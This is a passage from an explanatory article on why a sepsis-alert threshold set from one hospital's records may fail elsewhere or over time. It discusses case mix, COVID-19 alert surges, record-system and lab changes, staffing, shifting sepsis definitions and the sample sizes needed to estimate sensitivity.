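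Wong and colleagues think the patients differed in two ways, one of which was where their sepsis began. The model is probably better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital than sepsis that begins during their stay, which earlier research also found harder to predict. This fits the higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. It also fits the short warning time at Emory, since the software has little time to give a warning when a patient arrives already ill.

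Michigan and OHSU also had more complex patients, with more sepsis and longer stays. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 83 at OHSU, compared with 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth. Patients with more scores have more chances to cross a threshold by accident, which lowers the specificity per encounter. Wong and colleagues add a third possible cause, missing early blood counts, which relates more to hospital routines than to patients.

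The models also differed, because each health system had tuned its own on local patients. Michigan's 14 and Emory's 37 therefore come from two versions of the software, and a given score may not mean the same thing in both. The study cannot isolate the effect of using one hospital's threshold at another, which would require running one version of the model, with one threshold, at all four systems. The gap between Michigan and Emory may also be partly seasonal, because Emory's data cover August and September 2024, while Michigan's run from November to March.

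Tuning could also have made the hospitals look more alike than they are, by fitting each version to its local patients. The first Epic model, which had no option for local tuning, ran in the background at the same four systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, nearly twice the spread of the second model. This is only weak evidence that tuning narrowed the spread, because the second model also uses a different statistical method and different inputs.

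After the new model went live, each system's base rate did not differ significantly from its own historical rate, but the four systems' rates differed from one another by a factor of three. This supports the premise, because on this measure at least, a hospital's own past was a much better guide to its patients than another hospital was.

### Hospitals with sicker patients

In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) studied why the first Epic model did better at some hospitals than at others. They used more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several chronic conditions and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

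More sepsis would not by itself lower the AUROC. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Someone on chemotherapy can have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without an infection. As in the flu wave, a fixed threshold then produces more false alerts. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which of the three factors matters most, because a hospital with many cancer patients is also likely to have many patients with several conditions and many with sepsis.

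Patient mix also varies inside a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services of one institution, where a team of experts had confirmed each sepsis case as it happened. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis, compared with only 37.7% in intensive care. White blood cell counts and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it in some services. Lactate was the only variable that did so in all nine. Differences in patient numbers may explain part of the contrast, because an association reaches significance more easily in a service with more patients.

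Rule-based scores became less accurate in services where their inputs were less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable. A hospital that moves beds from one service to another could therefore change how well its threshold works, even if it admits only patients it would have admitted before. This risk seems greater with rule-based scores.

Because of this variation, an average over many hospitals is of little use to any one of them. A meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, so 0.65 may not describe the current version. But even for the first version, the average would have been far too low for one of the four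 sites that Wong and colleagues studied, where the AUROC was 0.84.

### A children's model in New York

Sepsis is much rarer among children in emergency departments. A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested Epic's pediatric sepsis model on 166,943 visits to eight New York facilities, and only 189 of them (0.11%) involved sepsis. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that the model identified 36% of the cases, with a PPV of 3%. It flagged 30% of the cases early.

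The PPV is low mostly because sepsis was rare among these children. These figures imply that an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 27, compared with 5 at the example hospital, but the odds before an alert were only about 1 to 880. TechTarget also mentions as a strength the negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of children without an alert did not have sepsis. However, software that never sent an alert would score 99.9% at this base rate.

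The rarity of cases doesn't explain the low sensitivity, which also varied between groups. The model caught 22% of cases among Black children, 14 percentage points below the overall figure. Sensitivity was also lower for children under five and at smaller community hospitals. With 189 cases in total, each subgroup figure must be based on few children.

Gaps like these mean that a threshold can lose sensitivity when only the mix of patients changes. If a quarter of the 189 children were Black, the sensitivity for the others would have to be about 41% to give 36% overall. At a hospital where Black children made up half of the cases, the same model and threshold would then catch about 31% of cases, even though the sensitivity within each group was unchanged.

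Differences in model performance between hospitals may not be the same for children as for adults. The adult model had lower AUROCs at the specialist centers, whereas the pediatric model missed more cases at the smaller hospitals. The findings use different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a community hospital could not have predicted the pediatric result from the adult one.

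Epic objected that the study used the Phoenix criteria for sepsis in children, while Epic's model uses different criteria. That difference could explain some of the missed cases. Epic also said that each organization validates and configures the model for its own patients, which implies that hospitals shouldn't expect a threshold to work elsewhere without local checks.

Epic also pointed to better results at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, apparently those in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025). The study compared 268,102 visits to two emergency departments before the alerts went live with 331,061 afterwards. The model predicted less accurately than its vendor had reported, yet children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. Other changes over those years could have contributed, but a threshold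 can evidently be useful even when it is less accurate than advertised.

The base rate in the later period was 0.34%, three times the New York rate. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at their New York values, the higher base rate alone would raise the PPV from 3% to about 8%. Some of the difference in base rates may come from the two studies' definitions, so it isn't clear how different the children were.

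### The first weeks of COVID-19

The best-known case of patient mix changing over time involves the first Epic model in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how many patients in four health systems reached a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The study aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

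| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the three weeks before to the three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher alert rate to the cancellation of elective surgery, which left fewer relatively healthy patients in the hospital, and to more severe illness among those who remained.

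The table makes it possible to separate these two causes. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, all 953 alerts would have remained and the alert rate would have been 953/6,634, or 14%. Emptying beds alone could not have raised the rate above 14%, because the rate would have been lower if any of the lost patients had set off alerts. The actual rate was 21%, so at least 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who filled the remaining beds, or in how staff examined and treated them.

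The weekly figures suggest that one cause came after the other. Two weeks after the first case, most of the drop in patient numbers had already happened, and the alert rate was 15%, close to what emptying beds alone could produce. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by only another 5%, while alerts rose by 44%. COVID-19 patients presumably arrived in large numbers during those three weeks.

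A hospital could not have predicted the change from its earlier log, because the alert rate had stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case. A hospital that had chosen its threshold to fit an alert budget over that period would have been well over the budget a month later. Alert rates generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied more.

At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but they note that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have identified people in real danger. Even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment, because the usual response to a sepsis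 alert assumes a bacterial infection.

### Fixed thresholds at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) is the closest thing to a direct test of the premise over time. It used records from two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained models on the older records to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, and set the thresholds on part of those records. They then applied the models and thresholds unchanged to later years. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, which develops such models.

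The AUROCs did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, and the researchers saw no surge in alerts during the pandemic. For sepsis, the results were as follows:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Nürtingen: base rate | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Nürtingen: alert rate | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
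| Bad Oeynhausen: AUROC | – | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: base rate | – | 3.70% | 3.86% | 3.89% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: alert rate | – | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

The results from Bad Oeynhausen are good evidence that a threshold can keep working for years. Alert rates for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury barely changed through a pandemic, at a hospital with very sick patients.

At Nürtingen, the alert rate for sepsis rose every year and was 45% higher in 2021 than in 2018, though the base rate was the same in both years. The share of missed cases stayed stable, so nearly all the additional alerts were false, and the PPV must have dropped by about 30%. The researchers call the increase slight, but it might not have seemed slight to a nurse who had to respond to the alerts.

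The rise began before the pandemic, although the largest yearly step came in 2021. The researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Stays also got longer, which gave the model more opportunities to alert. But records also grew at Bad Oeynhausen, where the alert rate stayed flat, so record growth can't be the whole explanation.

These findings do not necessarily contradict the American ones. In the 24 US hospitals, the alert rate doubled within three weeks, a jump that a yearly average would obscure. The German hospitals also used different models and may have had a different first wave.

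The AUROCs held steady, but calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals (only slightly at Bad Oeynhausen) and for delirium at Nürtingen. It did not shift for kidney injury. The researchers suspect that the cause is how they identified the outcomes. They identified sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and coding habits change, whereas they identified kidney injury from laboratory values. If they are right, part of the shift came from changes in coding rather than in patients. The codes also don't show when an illness began, so the researchers counted an alert as correct even if it came after the onset.

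The researchers concluded that the changes had not made the models less useful in practice. They based this on net benefit, which counts true alerts and subtracts false ones after weighting them by the harm-to-benefit ratio that belongs to a threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alerts}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alerts}}{N} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients. The sepsis threshold at Nürtingen was a risk of about 2.7%, so one true alert offsets 36 false ones. The threshold produced about 5.3 more false alerts per 100 patients in 2021 than in 2018, which by this formula lowers net benefit as much as losing 0.15 true alerts, out of at most 1.66. The researchers unsurprisingly found no significant difference between the years. Their conclusion is sound if false alerts do so little harm. Net benefit at such a low threshold is the wrong measure for a hospital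 with a fixed number of nurses to answer alerts.

### Why a stable AUROC is not enough

At Nürtingen, anyone who checked only the AUROC would have missed the change. The AUROC stays the same when all scores rise or fall together, even though the number of patients who reach the threshold changes.

A calculation for the example hospital shows how large the effect can be. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two bell curves with the same standard deviation, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88% correspond to an AUROC of 0.84. Now suppose that the hospital's patients become frailer and all scores in both groups rise by half a standard deviation, or that the patients become healthier and all scores fall by the same amount. The threshold and the 4% base rate stay the same.

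| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.84 | 60% | 88% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| All scores higher | 0.84 | 77% | 75% | 27.1% | 11.4% |
| All scores lower | 0.84 | 40% | 95% | 6.1% | 26.3% |

When scores are higher, staff receive almost twice as many alerts. When scores are lower, a larger share of alerts are true, which may please staff, but the software misses 60% of sepsis cases instead of 40%.

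This affects how to interpret the strongest evidence that sepsis models can move between hospitals. Duke University Hospital trained a neural network called Sepsis Watch on its patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues ran it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio, two in hospitals and two freestanding. The model came from a specialist center in another state, and its training data were at least four years old, yet the AUROC was above 0.9 at all four sites.

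Valan and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each department, first to reach a PPV of 20% and then to reach a sensitivity of 60%.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity when PPV is 20% | PPV when sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth (stand-alone) | 0.928 | 61.2% | 20.1% |
| Green (stand-alone) | 0.960 | 27.0% | 16.3% |

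Green had the highest AUROC but the worst results on the other two measures, most likely because fewer of its patients had sepsis. If each of the four departments set its threshold so that one alert in five was true, Akron City would catch three-quarters of its sepsis cases and Green about a quarter.

Valan and colleagues describe the model's performance as robust, with little variation between sites, and this is true of how well it ranks patients. But they fitted each threshold to the department's own data, so the study doesn't show how a threshold from Duke would have performed in Ohio. Instead of borrowing a threshold, they recommend running the model silently first, having front-line clinicians check whether the patients it flags deserve a review, and only then choosing a threshold.

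## Changes in equipment, software, staffing and clinical practice

A threshold can fail even when the same kinds of patients keep arriving. The software calculates its score from what staff and machines record, which can change even when a patient's condition does not. The argument's second premise is that the hospital will keep measuring and treating patients as it did during the six months of its log.

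### The patient and the record

Let $Z$ stand for a patient's true condition, which nobody observes completely, and $X$ for the recorded features, as before. Suppose that someone who knew $Z$ would learn nothing more about the risk from $X$. The risk for a given record is then an average over the conditions that could lie behind it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X)$$

A new case mix changes how common each condition is. A new device or charting habit changes $P(X \mid Z)$, the distribution of records for each condition, and therefore how likely each condition is given a particular record. A new treatment can change $P(Y=1 \mid Z)$, the risk for each condition. If a change in measurement or treatment alters the risk for a given record, it is a concept shift, even if it doesn't affect which patients the hospital admits.

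Suppose the example hospital's laboratory buys an analyzer that reads lactate 0.3 mmol/L higher than the old one. A patient whose reading would have been 1.8 now has 2.1 in the chart. A logistic regression model multiplies the reading by a fixed weight, so the log-odds of every tested patient rise by the same amount. A model built from decision trees, like the second Epic model, compares the reading with cut points, so scores change only for patients whose reading crosses a cut point. Some definitions of sepsis also count a lactate above 2 as a sign of organ failure. Under those definitions, the new analyzer adds sepsis cases to the log as well as alerts.

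In the bell-curve model of the example hospital, raising every score by only a fifth of a standard deviation lifts the alert rate from 13.9% to 18.5% and lowers the PPV from 17.2% to 14.6%. If the analyzer caused the shift, the hospital can restore both figures by raising the threshold by the same amount. But the alert rate could also rise because more patients have sepsis, and raising the threshold would then make the software miss some of them.

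Correcting the threshold is harder in practice, because the analyzer affects only patients who had a lactate test. No single new threshold restores the old results for both tested and untested patients. Subtracting 0.3 from each lactate reading before it reaches the model would work better, provided that someone tells the people who run the model about the analyzer.

A change in treatment can alter what an accurate measurement indicates about a patient. If a hospital starts giving all surgical patients a drug that lowers fever, their charts will correctly show lower temperatures, but a normal temperature will be weaker evidence against infection than it was in the log.

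### A new record system

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) examines the replacement of the record system in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2008. The new system gave every measurement a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

The researchers used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die in the unit. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year. One model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With the raw codes, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. The researchers then used expert knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that the two heart-rate codes were treated as one.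 With the grouped codes, the largest drop was 0.06. The patients were the same in both tests, so most of the 0.29 drop came from the codes.

Grouping helped all four model types, though one neural network still lost 0.13. When retrained every year on the raw codes, most models still performed poorly after the switch, and the one that began to recover needed about two years of new data.

Nestor and colleagues also show that the common practice of testing on a random sample from all years hides such failures. Tested this way, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on the raw codes, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested each year in order. A hospital that checks its threshold on a random part of the same six months can miss the same failures, because the test patients come from the same period as those used to choose the threshold.

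Using the raw codes is a worst case, since a hospital that changes its record system would normally translate the old codes into the new ones. The study is therefore most relevant to hospitals whose translation has gaps. It measured only how well the models ranked patients, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would have produced too many alerts or too few.

### Live data and stored data

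Hospitals often keep two copies of their data, a live feed for daily care and a research database that receives cleaned-up records later. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this difference affected a University of Michigan model that predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The model ran silently on the live feed for a year. The researchers then extracted the same year from the research database and compared both versions with the year before.

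| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 for an infection and 0 for none, so lower is better. The difference between the first two columns is the effect of time, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the data source. The AUROC fell by 0.011 overall, which is small enough to be chance. Time alone would have raised it by 0.005, and the live feed lowered it by 0.016. The Brier score worsened too, and time accounts for about nine-tenths of that change.

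Ötles and colleagues emphasize the AUROC and conclude that the data source mattered more than time. For a threshold, the Brier score is the more worrying result. Fewer than 1% of patients became infected, so almost all of the Brier score comes from patients who did not. Its rise means that their scores went up. (A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007, so these scores were far too high to be read as risks in either year.)

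The researchers had set the threshold in advance at the score that marked the top 5% in 2018–19. Its PPV fell from 3.6% in 2019–20 to 2.6% on the live feed a year later, although infections had become slightly more common. Higher scores among uninfected patients would produce this result. Both the year and the data source changed between the two measurements, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed to the fall.

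Of the model's roughly 8,000 features, 116 differed significantly between the two years. These included none of the 124 demographic features and only one of the 983 features about past diagnoses. Most of the changes were in the drugs patients received and where in the hospital they stayed. Seven of the ten measures of exposure to the infection on the ward also changed. This suggests that the patients' recorded demographics and past diagnoses stayed much the same while the hospital used its drugs and beds differently, as one might expect during the pandemic. However, rare features can change without reaching significance.

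Staff may enter non-urgent readings hours after taking them and backdate them. The research database later shows these readings at the time of measurement, as if the software could have used them then. The live feed also failed on 10 of 356 days. Scores from the live feed and the research database correlated at 0.9, but 46 patients had scores that differed by at least half of the full scale. For 41 of those patients, the feed had been down for many days of their stay.

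If a hospital recalculates the scores for its six months of records from a research database, it gives the model information that the live software would not have had. The hospital can avoid this problem by using the scores that the software stored at the time, as it does in silent mode.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

A changed code can also disable an alert. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid of anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert.

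Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert continued to fire for them. Patients who started the drug later would not have triggered even a working alert until a year had passed. The error therefore had no visible effect for the first year, and after that the number of alerts fell slowly. One of the researchers discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The alert had fired 23,519 times since the change, about 9,800 fewer than the team's estimate for a working alert.

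A software upgrade had the opposite effect. The system produced 1.24 million reminders in a period when the team would have expected about 381,000. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions to order mammograms and Pap smears. Users reported this immediately, whereas a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead malfunctioned for 850 days after someone apparently edited the wrong rule.

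The researchers then surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction. Upgrades and changed codes were the most common causes, and 24 officers had learned of malfunctions from users. The 29 were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across different organizations and record systems.

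These alerts followed simple rules. A sepsis score has dozens of inputs, so losing one code changes the result less, and the error is harder to spot because the software still produces a plausible number.

### A new version of the model

A hospital's threshold for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model may not work after an upgrade to the second, even though both versions give scores from 0 to 100. Researchers studied the first version at a threshold of 6, including when they counted alerts at 24 hospitals during the first weeks of COVID-19. For the second version, Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation.

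Tuttle and colleagues report that, under the second model, half of all hospitalizations at Tufts had a highest score of 3 or less, and a quarter reached about 13 or more. The old threshold of 6 would therefore have flagged between a quarter and half of all hospitalizations, while the threshold of 25 flagged about 14%.

The upgrade is an improvement. When Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second had a PPV of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. But a hospital that installed the better model and kept its threshold of 6 could still overwhelm its nurses with alerts. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025 and could face this problem when they upgrade.

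Retraining the same version on new local data can also change what a score means. Hospitals should therefore treat the old threshold as invalid after a vendor's update or a scheduled retraining, even if the nurses' screen looks the same.

A model trained on a few months of records can perform steadily when conditions don't change. Dutta and colleagues trained the second model on local records from the first five months of 2023 and kept it fixed during their silent test in 2024. They found no drift in its weekly performance over almost six months, but they tracked only AUROC and a similar measure for rare events, not the alert rate.

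### What a test order indicates before the result arrives

Doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient, so the order is itself a clue to the risk. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "informative presence" when the existence of a measurement carries information about a patient's health, and "informative observation" when its timing or frequency does.

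The timing of a laboratory test can predict survival better than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict three-year survival. For 118 of the 174 laboratory tests where they could compare timing with results, the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test predicted survival better than the results did.

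A high or low white blood cell count, for example, can be a sign of infection. Yet 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Similarly, survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, and above 95% for patients with an abnormal count at least a year after their previous one.

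The effect is probably weaker in a sepsis model. The Boston data mixed hospital patients with people who came in for checkups, which explained some but not all of the difference between night and day. But sicker patients do generate more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with severe disease, in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in the first class.

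Developers can use this information on purpose. Of the 36 articles on such methods that Sisk and colleagues reviewed, 24 added predictors such as whether or how often staff had done a test. Doing so often improves the predictions but also makes them depend on the hospital's habits.

Suppose doctors at the example hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. The hospital then tells its triage nurses to order one for every patient with a fever.

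| | Patients tested | Of these, with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors order on suspicion | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| Nurses order for every fever | 4,000 | 330 | 8% |

A model trained on the old records treats the order as a warning sign, so it will now give higher scores to 3,000 more patients. Only 80 of them (2.7%) have sepsis, which is below the hospital's base rate of 4%. The new rule may improve care, since staff now test 80 more patients with sepsis, but it makes the alerts worse. Sisk and colleagues say that models of this kind should be safe in the hospital that developed them, but this is true only while the hospital keeps the same rules for ordering tests.

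It isn't clear how much current sepsis scores rely on such clues. When Dutta and colleagues used only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. The lactate result is hard to interpret because precision improved as the AUROC fell, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were in the comparison. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, a similar test lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

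The first Epic model relied more heavily on what doctors did, and its predictors included antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment. At a hospital using that version, a new antibiotic policy could change the scores directly.

### Blood counts in the first hour

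Laboratory speed determines which patients get a usable score from the second Epic model. Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because it found that these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out everyone who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis encounters.

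The study set its thresholds to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the share of all cases that each threshold catches is lower and differs between the hospitals:

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity without them | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity with them | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

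The lower figures don't necessarily mean worse care, because patients who have sepsis within an hour of arrival are often visibly ill, and staff may recognize it without software.

Wong and colleagues attribute the differences to how hospitals organize their work, how many patients they have and how easily they can get laboratory results. All of these can change at a single hospital. If Michigan's laboratory became fast enough to cut the excluded share from 30% to 10%, the software would begin to score the kind of patients who were left out when its threshold was chosen. If a laboratory lost its night staff, more patients would go without a usable score, and the loss of sensitivity would not appear in a log that leaves them out.

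### Fewer nurses, same patients

A shortage of nurses could change the record in similar ways. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest, presumably because nurses check more often when they are worried. If a ward loses nurses and the rest check everyone less often, a gap in the chart is no longer a sign that a patient is doing well.

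Late entries could also delay alerts. At Emory, half of the correct alerts came less than 1.9 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. If the correct alerts depended on readings that busy nurses entered two hours late, most would come after onset. None of these studies measured nurse numbers or turnover, so their data can't show how large such effects are.

Staffing changes can alter the best threshold even when the patients and their scores stay the same. The example hospital's threshold produces seven or eight alerts a day. Suppose its team can check eight patients a day, and then staff cuts reduce this to four. If the team keeps the old threshold and answers alerts as they come, it will get to about half of them and find about 126 of the 400 sepsis cases in six months, instead of 240. If the hospital raises the threshold until only four patients a day reach it, the bell-curve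 model predicts that the team will find about 177.

The team could get the same result without a new threshold by always checking the patients with the highest scores first. But this is difficult when alerts arrive one at a time and the team has to decide about each before seeing the rest of the day's alerts.

When a ward has few nurses, the risk cut-off should be higher, because each false alert takes time away from patients who need it more. A cut-off of 10%, or 1/(1 + 9), treats a missed case as nine times as harmful as a false alert. If the harm of a false alert doubles and the harm of a missed case stays the same, the cut-off rises to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%.

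### A new definition of sepsis

Measured performance can change even if the patients, the scores and the alerts all stay the same. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against three definitions of sepsis:

| | Sepsis-3 | US quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis encounters | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Reported PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
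| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

The PPVs can't all refer to the same threshold. The Sepsis-3 figure is for a threshold of 9, at which about 42,000 encounters triggered an alert. Only 2,366 encounters met the definition for quality reporting, so the PPV under that definition could not have been higher than 5.6% even if the alerts had caught every case. If a hospital kept its threshold at 9 and switched from Sepsis-3 to this definition, its PPV would immediately fall by at least half.

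At the same time, its AUROC would rise from 0.89 to 0.94. Managers would think the software had improved if they followed the AUROC, but deteriorated if they followed the PPV. The median warning time would also grow by about an hour, because the onset falls at different times under the two definitions.

The differences in AUROC also make it harder to compare studies. The hospital trained this model to predict Sepsis-3, but the model ranked patients better under the definition used for quality reporting. An AUROC of 0.94 from one hospital and 0.85 from another may therefore come from equally good models.

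Definitions change while a threshold is in use. The revision of SOFA in October 2025 affects any count based on Sepsis-3, and an update to the surveillance definition was under consideration when Dutta and colleagues published their results in April 2026. If a hospital has kept the underlying vital signs, laboratory values and orders, it can apply the new definition to its old log and recalculate the threshold's earlier performance. Otherwise, it will be unable to tell whether an apparent decline in performance comes from the model or from the new definition.

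## How much six months of data can show

Even if nothing at the example hospital changes, it will admit different patients over the next six months, and the threshold will catch a somewhat different share of their sepsis cases. The third premise is that 10,000 admissions are enough to keep such chance differences small.

### Counting cases instead of admissions

The hospital calculated its sensitivity of 60% from the 400 patients with sepsis. With $n$ cases, the standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

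$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{Se\,(1-Se)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 4.8 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 55% to 65%. The 9,600 patients without sepsis don't enter the formula. A ward with 20 sepsis cases would have a margin of about 21 points. The formula is only approximate for so few cases, but a more accurate one would not narrow the range much.

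Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, turn the formula around to find how many patients a study needs. They suggest a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, which means a margin of 5 points on either side. For sensitivity, the required number of admissions is

$$N = \frac{Se\,(1-Se)}{SE^2 \cdot \pi}, \qquad SE = \frac{0.10}{2 \times 1.96}$$

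Their formulas give these results for the example hospital:

| | Estimate | Margin with 10,000 admissions | Admissions needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 4.8 points | 9,220 |
| PPV | 17.2% | 2.0 points | 1,575 |
| Specificity | 88% | 0.7 points | 169 |

The hospital has just enough data to estimate sensitivity, which requires 369 sepsis cases, and far more than enough for the other two. The target width is a matter of judgment. An interval 8 points wide would require about 14,400 admissions, while one 12 points wide would require only about 6,400.

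A rarer event requires more admissions for the same precision. In an example from Whittle and colleagues, 43% of COVID-19 inpatients deteriorated, so 949 patients provided about as many events as the example hospital gets from 10,000. The New York study of children had 166,943 visits but only 189 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity of 36% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take more than 300,000 visits.

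Storing more scores per patient doesn't solve the problem. With a new score every 15 minutes, a log can reach a million rows, but successive scores for one patient are similar, and the hospital still has only 400 patients with sepsis.

Older guidance set a fixed minimum number of events. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. For a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error is 9.6 percentage points with 100 events and 6.8 with 200.

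Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. They simulated 100 studies of a model whose predictions were correct by design, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies. A hospital with so little data could therefore adjust a score that was already accurate.

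In both of Whittle and colleagues' worked examples, checking calibration required more patients than estimating sensitivity or positive predictive value. This matters most to a hospital that uses a risk cut-off.

### How much the threshold itself depends on chance

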